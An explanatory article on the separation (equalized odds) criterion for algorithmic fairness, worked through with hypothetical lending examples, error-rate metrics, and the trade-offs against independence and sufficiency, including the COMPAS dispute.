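# The separation criterion: equal error rates across groups in credit decisions

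## How a lender turns a prediction into a decision

Separation is a statistical criterion for judging whether an automated decision treats groups fairly. It compares people with the same outcome. Among applicants who would repay a loan, each group must have the same chance of approval, and the same must hold among applicants who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed the criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* under the name "equalized odds" and tested it on American credit scores. Lending remains a common example in the field. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) use it throughout *Algorithmic Fairness*, a survey of competing definitions of fairness, alongside the decision to jail or release people awaiting trial.

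The criterion concerns a lender's mistakes. A lender makes mistakes because it has to decide before it can know who will repay, usually using a score.

### What a credit score predicts

A credit score is a number that sums up the risk of lending to a person. FICO (2026), whose scores are the most widely used in the United States, puts most of them on a scale from 300 to 850, where a higher number means a lower risk. It calculates the score from the person's credit report, the record of debts and payments that a credit bureau keeps. Payment history makes up about 35% of the score, the amounts owed 30%, the length of the credit history 15%, and new credit and the mix of credit types 10% each. The score does not include income, although a lender may ask about it separately.

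Developers build a credit score using data on borrowers whose behaviour they already know. According to FICO's *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*, the company compares two snapshots of the same credit file, taken 24 months apart. The earlier snapshot supplies the information for the prediction, and the later one shows whether the person was a good or bad payer. A statistical model then finds the features of the earlier snapshot that best distinguish good payers from bad ones. This requires many examples of both, and bad payers are scarce. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) gives a traditional rule of thumb of at least 1,500 bad accounts.

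A new applicant's score reflects how people with similar files behaved in the past. If 90 of every 100 people with a certain score repaid, the lender can expect about ten defaults among the next hundred, but it cannot tell which ten. The Federal Reserve notes that even the best-rated loans might default and the worst-rated might be repaid. Scores still tend to outperform loan officers' judgment. In one card issuer's controlled experiment, which the Federal Reserve cites from an industry comment, scoring led to 15% more approvals than human judgment did, and the default rate after two years was 11% lower.

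### What counts as default

Definitions of default vary, but it usually means being more than 90 days behind on a debt. Equifax, one of the three large American credit bureaus, describes the FICO score it sells as an indicator of how likely a consumer is to fall more than 90 days behind within the next 24 months. Under the international bank capital rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a borrower is in default when a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or when the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay in full. National supervisors may extend the 90-day limit to as many as 180 days for retail loans. Someone who falls 100 days behind and then pays everything could therefore count as a defaulter in one country but not in another.

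A default rate also depends on which debts it counts. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores from 2003 and counted a person as a defaulter if any of their accounts went unpaid for at least 90 days in the following 18 to 24 months. By this definition, 18% of people with a score of 620, a common cutoff for prime loans, default, but their chance of defaulting on a particular new loan is only about 2%. In the worked example below, default means failing to repay the loan the applicant is asking for.

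### Where the lender sets the cutoff

The lender picks a cutoff score, approves applicants who score above it, and refuses the rest. Real lenders also vary the interest rate and other terms, but most of the fairness literature treats the decision as a simple yes or no. The score itself doesn't determine where the cutoff should be, and FICO leaves each lender to choose one based on the level of risk it finds acceptable.

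A lender that wants to make money compares the interest it would earn with the money it would lose. Let *G* be its gain on a loan that the borrower repays, *L* its loss on a loan that ends in default, and *p* the applicant's probability of repaying. On average, approval brings in

*p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

and refusal brings in nothing. Approval pays when *p* is greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). The most profitable cutoff is the score at which the probability of repayment equals that fraction, provided that higher scores really do go with higher probabilities.

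Hardt and colleagues consider a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of repaying, for example one that gains $18 on each good loan and loses $82 on each bad one. Lending to someone who defaults costs this lender about 4.6 times (82/18) as much as refusing someone who would have repaid.

Other assumptions give a very different cutoff. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021), which compares fairness methods on seven sets of loan data, assumes that a lender earns 26.64 cents on each euro lent to a borrower who repays. It also assumes that 55% of defaulters eventually pay everything back, that 10% pay nothing, and that losses on the remaining 35% are spread evenly between those extremes. The average loss is then 27.5 cents per euro lent to a defaulter, and the lender would break even at a repayment probability of only about 51%. Hardt and colleagues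 instead worked backwards from a cutoff in common use. The cutoff is a business choice, and two lenders using the same score can reasonably choose different ones.

### Four possible results

In a hypothetical group A of 1,000 applicants, 900 would repay and 100 would default, a default rate of 10%. The lender applies its cutoff and approves 740 people, of whom 720 would repay and 20 would default.

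| Group A | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 720 | 20 | 740 |
| Refused | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Every applicant falls into one of the four inner cells. The lender is right about the 720 repayers it approves and the 80 defaulters it refuses. It is wrong about the 180 repayers it refuses and the 20 defaulters it approves. (The example assumes knowledge that no real lender has, since a refused applicant has no loan to repay.)

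More than two thirds of the people in the refused row would have repaid, but the lender makes more money by refusing them because it gains $18 on each good loan and loses $82 on each bad one. It earns $12,960 on its 720 good loans and loses $1,640 on the 20 bad ones, for a profit of $11,320. If it approved all 1,000 applicants, its profit would be only $8,000. If it lowered the cutoff just enough to admit 100 more people, of whom 75 would repay, it would gain $1,350 on the 75 and lose $2,050 on the other 25. That would leave it $700 worse off, so a lender with these gains and losses will refuse such a group.

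Two rates describe how the decision falls on each kind of applicant:

- The true positive rate is the share of repayers whom the lender approves: 720 of 900, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of defaulters whom the lender approves: 20 of 100, or 20%.

Subtracting each approval rate from 100% gives the refusal rate. The lender refuses 20% of repayers (the false negative rate) and 80% of defaulters (the true negative rate). If two groups have equal true positive rates, their false negative rates are also equal.

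The false positive rate is the share of defaulters who got a loan, which is easy to confuse with the share of loans that go bad. The lender's false positive rate is 20%, but only 20 of its 740 loans, or 2.7%, go bad.

"Positive" here means approved. Mitchell and colleagues also code repayment and approval as 1 in their lending example. In their jail example, 1 stands for rearrest and for detention, so a false positive is a person whom the court detains but who would not have been rearrested. Some writers on credit treat default as the "positive" outcome, because default is the event they want to detect. Their false positive is a repayer whom the lender refuses, so their false positive rate is 100% minus the true positive rate as defined above. Both conventions give Group A a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, but they can give different rates. If the lender approved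 70% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, the other convention would give a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30%.

### Protected groups and proxies

A protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. Regulation B, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, lists these characteristics for American lenders. Its *§ 1002.1 Authority, scope and purpose* covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance, and the good-faith use of consumer credit rights. The rule applies to scoring systems as well as to human judgment.

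The obvious safeguard is to keep the characteristic out of the model, and American credit scores are already built this way. FICO leaves out race, religion, national origin, age, sex, marital status and where the person lives, and cites this as a reason why its scores are not unfair to minorities.

Average scores still differ widely between groups. The Federal Reserve matched the 2003 credit files to Social Security records, which hold the demographic details that credit files lack, and ranked everyone's score from TransUnion, another large bureau, on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 54.8 for Asians, 54.0 for non-Hispanic whites, 38.2 for Hispanics and 25.6 for blacks. People under 30 averaged 34.3 and people aged 62 or over 68.1. The groups may also differ in their circumstances and payment records, so these gaps do not prove that the score picks up race or age itself. When the Federal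 Reserve allowed for age, sex, marital status, an estimate of income based on neighbourhood and other features of the area, the gap between whites and blacks shrank by more than half and the gap between whites and Hispanics by about three quarters.

A deleted characteristic can still influence the model through a proxy, a remaining feature that stands in for it. According to the Federal Reserve, this requires the characteristic to be correlated with both repayment and the feature. Suppose, for example, that older people repay more reliably for reasons that no credit file records. The model does not have each person's age, but it does have the age of their oldest account. Long credit histories then predict repayment partly because older people tend to have them, so the model gives long histories extra weight. As a result, a 24-year-old with a perfect repayment record gets a lower score partly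 because of their age.

Many features together can be a very good proxy for group membership, even though each one alone is usually a rough proxy. Hardt and colleagues call this problem "redundant encodings". Mitchell and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which some combination of the other features reproduces the group variable almost exactly. The model then makes the same predictions with or without the group variable, so a lender that applies one cutoff to everyone without looking at race makes the same decisions as one that openly uses race to maximize its profit.

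### Which quantities should be equal?

Knowing a score's inputs is not enough to tell whether it is fair, so Hardt and colleagues test the results. Their test needs only each applicant's group, the lender's decision and the outcome. With these, one can draw up the table above for a second group and compare it with group A's.

But the table contains several quantities that one might compare. The lender approves 74% of group A. It approves 80% of the repayers and 20% of the defaulters. Of the people it approves, 97% repay, and of the people it refuses, 69% would have repaid. Which of these figures ought to be the same in both groups? The three main criteria give different answers:

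- **Separation:** the true positive rate and the false positive rate.
- **Independence:** the approval rate, whatever the outcomes.
- **Sufficiency:** the repayment rate among people with the same score or decision.

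## What separation requires

Separation requires a lender's decision to be statistically independent of group membership, given whether the applicant would repay or default. Among applicants who would repay, the lender must approve the same proportion of each group. Approval rates must also be equal across groups among applicants who would default.

Approval rates can still differ between groups. If a larger share of one group repays, the lender can approve a larger share of that group. Hardt and colleagues allow the decision to depend on the group, but only through the outcome.

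Let *D* stand for the decision (1 for approval, 0 for refusal) and *Y* for the outcome (1 for repayment, 0 for default). The formal definition is

*D* ⊥ group | *Y*

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". For two groups and a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to two equalities:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, group B)

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group A) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 0, group B)

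The upper line requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the lower line requires equal false positive rates. Refusal rates among applicants with the same repayment outcome are then also equal across groups.

The criterion has several names. Hardt and colleagues called it "equalized odds" when they presented it at the machine learning conference NIPS. That name is slightly inaccurate, because the definition compares probabilities, while in statistics the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. (Equal probabilities do give equal odds.) *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova calls it "error rate balance". "Separation" comes from a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, whose chapter *Classification* includes a diagram in which the outcome stands between the group and the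 score and so separates them.

*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) adds "conditional procedure accuracy equality" and "disparate mistreatment" to the list. But Mitchell and colleagues report a wider use of "disparate mistreatment" that also covers sufficiency and overall accuracy, so readers may need to check which rates a writer means.

### A second group of applicants

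In group A of the running example, the lender approved 80% of the 900 repayers and 20% of the 100 defaulters. Group B also has 1,000 applicants, but 700 would repay and 300 would default. To give group B the same rates, the lender must approve 560 of the 700 repayers (80%) and 60 of the 300 defaulters (20%).

| Group B | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 560 | 60 | 620 |
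| Refused | 140 | 240 | 380 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

All four inner cells of group B's table differ from group A's, yet the decisions satisfy separation because a repayer has an 80% chance of approval in either group and a defaulter has a 20% chance. The lender approves 620 people in group B and 740 in group A, but separation does not require these totals to match.

### Equal opportunity

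Hardt and colleagues also defined a weaker criterion, equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. They regard repayment as the "advantaged" outcome and want people who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in every group. The criterion places no condition on people who would default. Any decision rule that satisfies separation also satisfies equal opportunity, but the reverse does not hold. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* uses the term "predictive equality" for equal false positive rates alone.

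A lender could satisfy equal opportunity without reading group B's applications. If it assessed group A as before and approved 80% of group B by lottery, it would approve about 560 of group B's repayers and 240 of its defaulters. The true positive rate would be 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate would be 20% in group A and 80% in group B, which violates separation.

Requiring equal true positive rates protects people who would repay in one group from being refused more often than those in another. Without this condition, a lender could refuse 20% of the repayers in one group and 40% in the other. Kozodoi and colleagues describe the harm to a creditworthy person who is refused as a missed chance to improve their social and economic position.

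It is harder to say whom equal false positive rates protect, because an approved defaulter gets a loan but cannot repay it. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that such a borrower ends up in debt and will find it harder to borrow in future. On this view, the lottery harms group B, because the lender approves 80% of the group's applicants who cannot repay.

Hardt and colleagues describe such a gap as a disadvantage for the other group. In their data, the credit score is more accurate for white people than for minorities. A lender that follows equal opportunity can use this accuracy to reject a larger share of the white applicants who would default, so they have a harder time getting a loan than minority applicants who would default. Separation rules out the gap whichever group it disadvantages. Which group that is depends on whether a loan that ends in default benefits or harms the borrower.

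### More than two groups or results

The general definition works for any number of groups, decisions and outcomes. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, give credit tiers as an example of a decision that is not binary. They warn that the usual shortcut, comparing one category with all the others merged, can hide differences among the merged categories.

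Suppose a lender offers some applicants an ordinary loan, offers others an expensive one and refuses the rest. Among group A's repayers, 60% are offered the ordinary loan, 20% are offered the expensive loan and 20% are refused. Among group B's repayers, the figures are 40%, 40% and 20%. If either loan counts as approval, the true positive rate is 80% in both groups, so there is no visible disparity among repayers. But if the three decisions are compared separately, the lender violates separation, because repayers in group B are twice as likely to be offered the expensive loan.

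Equal opportunity does not extend in the same way. Grazioso and colleagues list it as "not generalizable" beyond two classes.

### A score and a single cutoff

The score itself can also satisfy separation, if repayers' scores have the same distribution in every group and defaulters' scores do too. This is a stronger requirement than the one Kozodoi and colleagues define for credit scoring, which applies "at a cutoff".

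A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the true positive rate on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible cutoff. With the cutoff at the top of the scale, the lender approves nobody, so both rates are 0%. As the cutoff falls, both rates rise, until the lender approves everyone and both reach 100%. The better the score predicts repayment, the closer the curve comes to the upper left corner, where the lender would approve every repayer and no defaulters.

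Each group has its own curve. A lender's decisions satisfy separation if its cutoff puts all the groups at the same point on the plot. The score satisfies separation only if this happens at every cutoff.

Suppose a cutoff of 620 gives both groups a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. A cutoff of 660 gives rates of 65% and 10% in group A, but 55% and 12% in group B. The lender satisfies separation at 620 but violates it if it becomes more cautious and moves to 660, although neither the score nor the applicants have changed. If the score itself satisfied separation, any cutoff would too. Hardt and colleagues note that the same is true of any other rule based on the score alone.

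A score can also violate the criterion when the two groups' curves have the same shape. Suppose that repayers and defaulters in group B both score 20 points lower than their counterparts in group A. The two curves then trace the same line, but a cutoff of 620 for group A falls at the same point as a cutoff of 600 for group B. A lender that applies 620 to everyone will approve a smaller share of both repayers and defaulters in group B than in group A. Hardt and colleagues call such curves "matching" rather than "identical", and stress that a score with matching curves can still be biased. A lender could correct the bias in this example by setting group B's cutoff 20 points lower.

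Summary figures for a score can miss such problems. One common figure is the area under the ROC curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores higher than a randomly chosen defaulter. In the example above, the area is the same for both groups. Mitchell and colleagues also list two criteria that compare average scores. "Balance for the positive class" requires repayers to have the same average score in every group, and "balance for the negative class" requires the same of defaulters. But if all of group A's repayers score 700, while half of group B's score 600 and half 800, the averages are equal. A lender with a cutoff of 620 would then refuse half of group B's repayers and none of group A's.

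### Rules that always satisfy separation

A lender that could foresee every outcome would approve everyone who would repay and no one who would default. Its true positive rate would be 100% and its false positive rate 0% in every group, regardless of the groups' default rates. In the running example, it would approve 900 people in group A and 700 in group B.

Hardt and colleagues present this as an advantage over independence, which would rule out these perfect decisions because the two approval rates differ. Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021) say in *FairBalance* that this is why the criterion is so widely used. Greater accuracy also makes separation easier to achieve. If a lender approves at least 95% of repayers and at most 5% of defaulters in every group, neither rate can differ between groups by more than five percentage points.

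Useless rules that ignore everything about the applicant, including the group, also satisfy separation. A lender that approves everyone has true and false positive rates of 100% in every group, and one that refuses everyone has rates of 0%. If it holds a lottery that approves 30% of applicants, both rates are 30%. On the ROC plot, these rules all lie on the diagonal from the lower left corner to the upper right. They can also lose money. The lender in the running example would lose $12,000 by approving everyone in group B. For this reason, Hardt and colleagues look for the least costly rule among those that satisfy separation.

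A violation of separation does not prove that the lender acted unfairly. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases. In one, the score uses a feature such as the languages an applicant speaks at home, which helps to predict repayment only because it reveals the applicant's group. In the other, the score uses only a feature such as income, which differs between the groups but directly determines the chance of repayment. The first score looks like profiling and the second does not, yet both violate separation. The groups, outcomes and scores have exactly the same joint distribution in both cases, so no test that uses only these three can tell the cases apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend their criterion as a way to find and measure possible problems, which then need investigation.

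### Measuring the size of a violation

Error rates in real data rarely match exactly across groups, so an auditor needs to know how far apart they are. One gap is between the groups' true positive rates, and the other is between their false positive rates. Software packages usually combine the two gaps into a single number.

Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, reports the larger of the two gaps by default and their average on request. With more than two groups, each gap is the difference between the highest and lowest group rates. A result of zero means all groups have the same rates.

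The choice between the larger gap and the average gap matters most when only one rate differs between groups. In the lottery example, the true positive gap is zero and the false positive gap is 60 percentage points, so the average is 30. An auditor who wants to limit both gaps should use the larger one, since a limit of 10 points on the average would still allow a gap of 20 points in one of the rates.

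### When the gaps cancel

Averaging goes wrong if the gaps keep their plus and minus signs. Suppose the lender treats group A as before, with rates of 80% and 20%, but approves 490 of group B's 700 repayers and 90 of its 300 defaulters. Group B's rates are then 70% and 30%. The lender refuses a larger share of good applicants in group B and approves a larger share of bad ones. It is wrong about 300 people in group B and only 200 in group A. But the average of the signed gaps is

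[(70 − 80) + (30 − 20)] / 2 = 0

AIF360, a fairness toolkit from IBM, uses this formula for its "average odds difference", and its documentation incorrectly states that a value of 0 indicates equality of odds. As Yu and colleagues explain, zero means only that the two rates have the same sum in each group, and here both sums are 100. Separation also requires the true positive gap to be zero. AIF360 also offers an "average odds error", which drops the minus signs before averaging and correctly gives 10 points.

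The same problem affects research on credit. Kozodoi and colleagues measure separation with a formula that combines false positive and false negative rates. Because the false negative rate is 100% minus the true positive rate, their formula works out to the absolute value of the signed average. They describe it as an average absolute difference and treat zero as perfect separation, but it gives zero for the example above. Two large gaps in opposite directions could therefore produce a low value in their comparison of fairness methods.

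*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) uses a similar formula in which the false negative gap has the opposite sign. This formula detects the violation above but misses a different one. Suppose a lender approves 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in one group, and 60% and 20% in another. The lender favours the first group among both repayers and defaulters, but that group's false positive rate is 20 points higher and its false negative rate 20 points lower, so the two gaps cancel. The table compares the four measures, in percentage points.

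| Measure | 70% and 30% against 80% and 20% | 80% and 40% against 60% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Larger gap | 10 | 20 |
| Average gap, signs dropped first | 10 | 20 |
| Signed average of true and false positive gaps | 0 | 20 |
| Signed average of false negative and false positive gaps | 10 | 0 |

The signed average of the true and false positive gaps shows which group the lender tends to favour with approvals, but people often misread zero as equality. IBM's *Average odds difference metric*, a page for users of its AI governance software, explains a score of 0 as "Both groups have equal odds". The Alan Turing Institute's *Average Odds Difference* equates zero with perfect fairness under equalized odds, although it also lists as a limitation that the differences can offset each other.

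An average odds difference near zero can be misleading. The documentation for Holistic AI's *average_odds_diff* calls anything between −0.1 and 0.1 acceptable. *Fairness Metrics* gives an example in which two groups have true positive rates of 70% and 40% and false positive rates of 20% and 40%. The signed average of the two differences is 0.05, which is within the acceptable range, although the true positive rates differ by 30 percentage points.

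In April 2024, someone complained on AIF360's *Issues* page that the toolkit wrongly presents its measure as a relaxed version of equalized odds. When a contributor proposed adding an average to Fairlearn, its maintainers discussed the cancellation and decided to take absolute values before averaging. One maintainer preferred calculating the two error rates separately, because that makes any trade-off between them easier to see.

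## How separation treats groups with different default rates

Under separation, a lender may approve a smaller share of a group that defaults more often. How much smaller depends on how well the lender can tell repayers from defaulters.

Let *r* be a group's repayment rate, and let TPR and FPR be the true and false positive rates. Repayers make up a share *r* of the group and defaulters a share 1 − *r*, so the lender's approval rate for the whole group is

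*r* × TPR + (1 − *r*) × FPR

which rearranges to

approval rate = FPR + *r* × (TPR − FPR)

In the running example, the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups. Group A's repayment rate is 90%, so its approval rate is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. Group B's repayment rate is 70%, so its approval rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%.

### The approval gap

When two groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one approval rate from the other leaves

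approval gap = repayment gap × (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the approval gap is 20 points × 0.6 = 12 points. *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions* (McNamara, 2019) proves this formula and shows that, when groups repay at different rates, the approval gap favours the same group as the repayment gap but is always smaller. This holds if the lender does better than chance but makes some mistakes, because TPR − FPR then lies strictly between 0 and 1.

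The lender's mistakes make the gap in approval rates smaller than the gap in repayment rates. In group A, the lender refuses 180 repayers and approves 20 defaulters, so it approves 160 fewer people than would repay. In group B, it refuses 140 repayers and approves 60 defaulters, so it approves only 80 fewer. A more accurate lender would have a wider approval gap. The gap would be zero if the lender chose applicants by lottery, 18 percentage points if it approved 95% of repayers and 5% of defaulters in each group, and the full 20 points if it made no mistakes.

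A lender whose approval gap matches the repayment gap therefore violates separation, unless it makes no mistakes. McNamara found the same pattern in criminal records from Broward County, Florida, after training a simple statistical model to predict who would reoffend. The reoffending rates were 54.1% for African-Americans and 39.9% for everyone else, and the model's average predictions were close to both, at 55.2% and 40.7%. But among people who did not reoffend, the average predicted risk was 47.8% for African-Americans and 36.2% for the others. The gap was similar among those who did reoffend.

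When error rates are only nearly equal across groups, the approval gap can vary widely. Suppose the overall TPR is 80% and the overall FPR is 20%, and each group's rate may differ by up to 5% of its overall value. A group's TPR can then be anywhere from 76% to 84%, and its FPR from 19% to 21%. With the repayment rates in the example, the approval gap under McNamara's limits is between 5.2 and 18.8 percentage points.

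### Independence

Independence requires the approval gap to be zero. By the formula above, a lender can satisfy both separation and independence only if the groups' repayment rates are equal or its TPR equals its FPR. If TPR equals FPR, its decisions are no better than a lottery. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of their survey, reports the same result for scores.

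Even a lender with perfect foresight would have to change its decisions to satisfy independence. In the example, the cheapest way to equalize approval rates would be to refuse 200 applicants in group A who would repay, which would cut the lender's profit of $28,800 by $3,600. Approving 200 of group B's defaulters instead would cut it by $16,400. Neither change would help group B's repayers, because the lender was already approving all of them.

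Independence also doesn't restrict which members of a group the lender approves. Hardt and colleagues object that a lender could accept qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages match. They add that this can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one of the groups. Suppose the lender assesses group A as before but approves 74% of group B by lottery. About 222 of its 740 loans to group B would end in default, compared with 20 of the 740 to group A.

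The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the longer-term harm with a hiring example. A company hires from two groups at the same rate, but selects applicants carefully in one and carelessly in the other. The carelessly chosen employees then perform worse on average, which gives their group a bad track record. A lender that ran the lottery would damage group B's credit histories in the same way.

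When one group repays less often, equal approval rates (independence) require the lender to approve that group's repayers, its defaulters or both at a higher rate than their counterparts in the other group. Hardt and colleagues found in their credit score data that, with a single cutoff for everyone, black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying for loans than others who would not default. Under independence, black people who would not default qualified more easily than their counterparts.

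There are still reasons to prefer independence. It needs no data on outcomes, so outsiders can check it even when nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. It also suits people who think the link between group and repayment is itself unjust and should not affect who gets a loan. McNamara compares this dispute to the political argument over redistribution and doubts that either side will win it outright.

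### Default rates among approved borrowers

Separation allows people who receive the same decision to default at different rates depending on their group, which sufficiency forbids. The two groups in the example have identical error rates, but their approved loans default at very different rates.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 740 | 620 |
| Approved applicants who default | 2.7% | 9.7% |
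| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 69.2% | 36.8% |
| Average profit per loan | $15.30 | $8.32 |

The lender mistakenly approves the same proportion of defaulters in both groups, but group B has three times as many defaulters, so it approves 60 of them in group B and 20 in group A. As a result, an approved applicant from group B is more than three times as likely to default as one from group A.

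Mitchell and colleagues see separation as closer to the applicants' point of view, because it requires the lender to treat people alike if they would behave alike. They see sufficiency as closer to the lender's, because the lender knows only its own prediction when it decides. A lender that sees a 9.7% default rate in group B and 2.7% in the other group has a reason to treat future approvals differently, for example by charging group B more.

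### Why separation and sufficiency conflict

A short calculation shows why the lender in the example could not remove the difference by choosing applicants better while keeping its error rates equal.

Good loans go to a share *r* × TPR of all applicants in a group, and bad loans to a share (1 − *r*) × FPR. Dividing the second by the first gives the number of bad loans for each good one. Let PPV, the positive predictive value, be the share of approved applicants who repay. The number of bad loans per good loan is then also (1 − PPV) / PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for FPR gives

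FPR = TPR × [*r* / (1 − *r*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV]

The false positive rate, here the share of defaulters who are approved, equals the true positive rate times the group's odds of repayment times the ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants. For group A, where 10% of applicants default, this is 0.8 × 9 × (20/720) = 0.2. For group B, where 30% default, it is 0.8 × (7/3) × (60/560) = 0.2. The groups have the same true positive rate but different odds of repayment, so the ratio of defaulters to repayers among approved applicants has to differ to keep the false positive rates equal.

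Now suppose the lender wants only 2.7% of its loans in each group to go bad, while still approving 80% of repayers in each. Group A's false positive rate stays at 20%, but group B's must fall to about 5%, which means approving only about 16 of its 300 defaulters instead of 60. Default rates among borrowers would then be equal, but defaulters in group B would be less likely to be approved than those in group A.

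*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this equation to show that groups with different underlying rates cannot have both equal PPVs and equal error rates. The "positive" outcome in that paper is reoffending, but the algebra is the same for repayment.

The conflict disappears if the groups have the same repayment rate, because the middle term is then equal too. Among approved applicants, it also disappears if the lender approves no defaulters. For example, the lender could approve half of the repayers in each group and nobody else. Every loan would then be repaid, and the error rates would match. But sufficiency also covers refused applicants, and of the people this lender refuses, 82% in group A and 54% in group B would have repaid. To satisfy sufficiency for both approved and refused applicants while keeping error rates equal, the lender would also have to approve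 every repayer, which requires perfect predictions.

### The same conflict for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about three conditions for scores that are probabilities. The score must be calibrated within each group, so that 80% of the people in each group with a score of 80% repay. Repayers must have the same average score in both groups, and so must defaulters.

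If a score is calibrated within a group, the group's average score equals its repayment rate. Let *x* be the average score of defaulters and *y* the average score of repayers, each the same in both groups. In the running example, the conditions become

Group A: 0.1*x* + 0.9*y* = 0.9

Group B: 0.3*x* + 0.7*y* = 0.7

Each equation describes a line, and the two lines cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every defaulter would need a score of 0% and every repayer a score of 100%, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had the same repayment rate, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The lender could then satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though that score would be useless for choosing between applicants.

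The proof does not depend on how the lender arrives at its scores, so it applies to a loan officer's judgment as much as to an algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if repayment rates are nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. They do not recommend one condition over another.

A prediction can partly satisfy both criteria. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a prediction departs from separation and from sufficiency, and map the possible combinations. When the applicants' data contain everything that group membership could reveal about repayment, the best combinations form a smooth curve. A small departure from perfect sufficiency may then bring a relatively large improvement in separation. The trade-off can be worse if the data omit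 relevant information about the group. If the data reveal less about applicants' groups than repayment itself does, no prediction based on those data can fully satisfy sufficiency. This could happen when a lender removes group membership and its proxies from the data.

Benger and Ligett also found an exception for outcomes with more than two values. A lending example would be a loan with three payments, where members of one group miss each payment with probability one half and members of the other with probability one quarter. The outcome is the exact pattern of missed payments, and the prediction gives only their number. This prediction satisfies both criteria, although it does not identify which payments the borrower will miss. It has little practical value because lenders would need to know in advance exactly how many payments each borrower will miss.

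### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became widely known through an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that about the same proportion of high-risk defendants of each race went on to reoffend. In lending terms, ProPublica objected that the tool rejected too many good applicants from one group, while Northpointe answered that rejected applicants from both groups would default at about the same rate, which is one half of sufficiency.

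Both were right about the numbers. In the records of 6,150 Broward County defendants that Chouldechova examined, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, a tool with imperfect predictions and equal PPVs had to have unequal error rates. Some critics thought ProPublica had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found a substantial imbalance at the higher cutoff they preferred.

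### Calibrated scores and equal error rates together

Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) argue in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* that people have read too much into these results. The proofs apply two criteria to the same thing, either a score or a decision. Reich and Vijaykumar instead require calibration of the score and equal error rates in the decisions based on it. This is often possible, even with a single cutoff for everyone.

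The decisions in the running example show how. Suppose an agency gives the lender a score with only two values per group, each equal to the actual repayment rate of the people who receive it:

| | Higher score | Lower score |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 97.3% (740 people) | 69.2% (260 people) |
| Group B | 90.3% (620 people) | 36.8% (380 people) |

The score is calibrated within each group, so it gives the correct repayment rate and the lender has no reason to look at an applicant's group. A lender that breaks even at a repayment rate of 82% will approve applicants who score higher and refuse those who score lower, and its error rates will be 80% and 20% in both groups.

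This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' result because the score itself still fails their conditions. Repayers have an average score of 91.7% in group A and 79.6% in group B. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's result because the decisions violate sufficiency. Approved applicants still default at rates of 2.7% in group A and 9.7% in group B, and Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge that this difference remains.

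The method works only if, in each group, the approved applicants have a repayment rate at or above the lender's cutoff and the refused applicants have one below it. Suppose the lender approved 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups. In group B, it would approve 420 repayers and 120 defaulters, a repayment rate of 77.8%. A lender with an 82% cutoff would not make those decisions using any calibrated score. More informative data make the conditions easier to meet because they allow a higher true positive rate at the same false positive rate.

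To build a score, Reich and Vijaykumar start from the most accurate estimate of each applicant's chance of repaying. They first find the pair of error rates that meets the conditions at the lowest cost to the lender. They then randomly reassign some applicants to other score values, choosing the reassignment that gives the most accurate calibrated score with those error rates. The new score deliberately contains less information than the original. A lender who had the original could usually do better with it, so the method depends on the lender seeing only the new score. It also requires knowing the lender's cutoff, at least approximately.

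### Results on simulated lending

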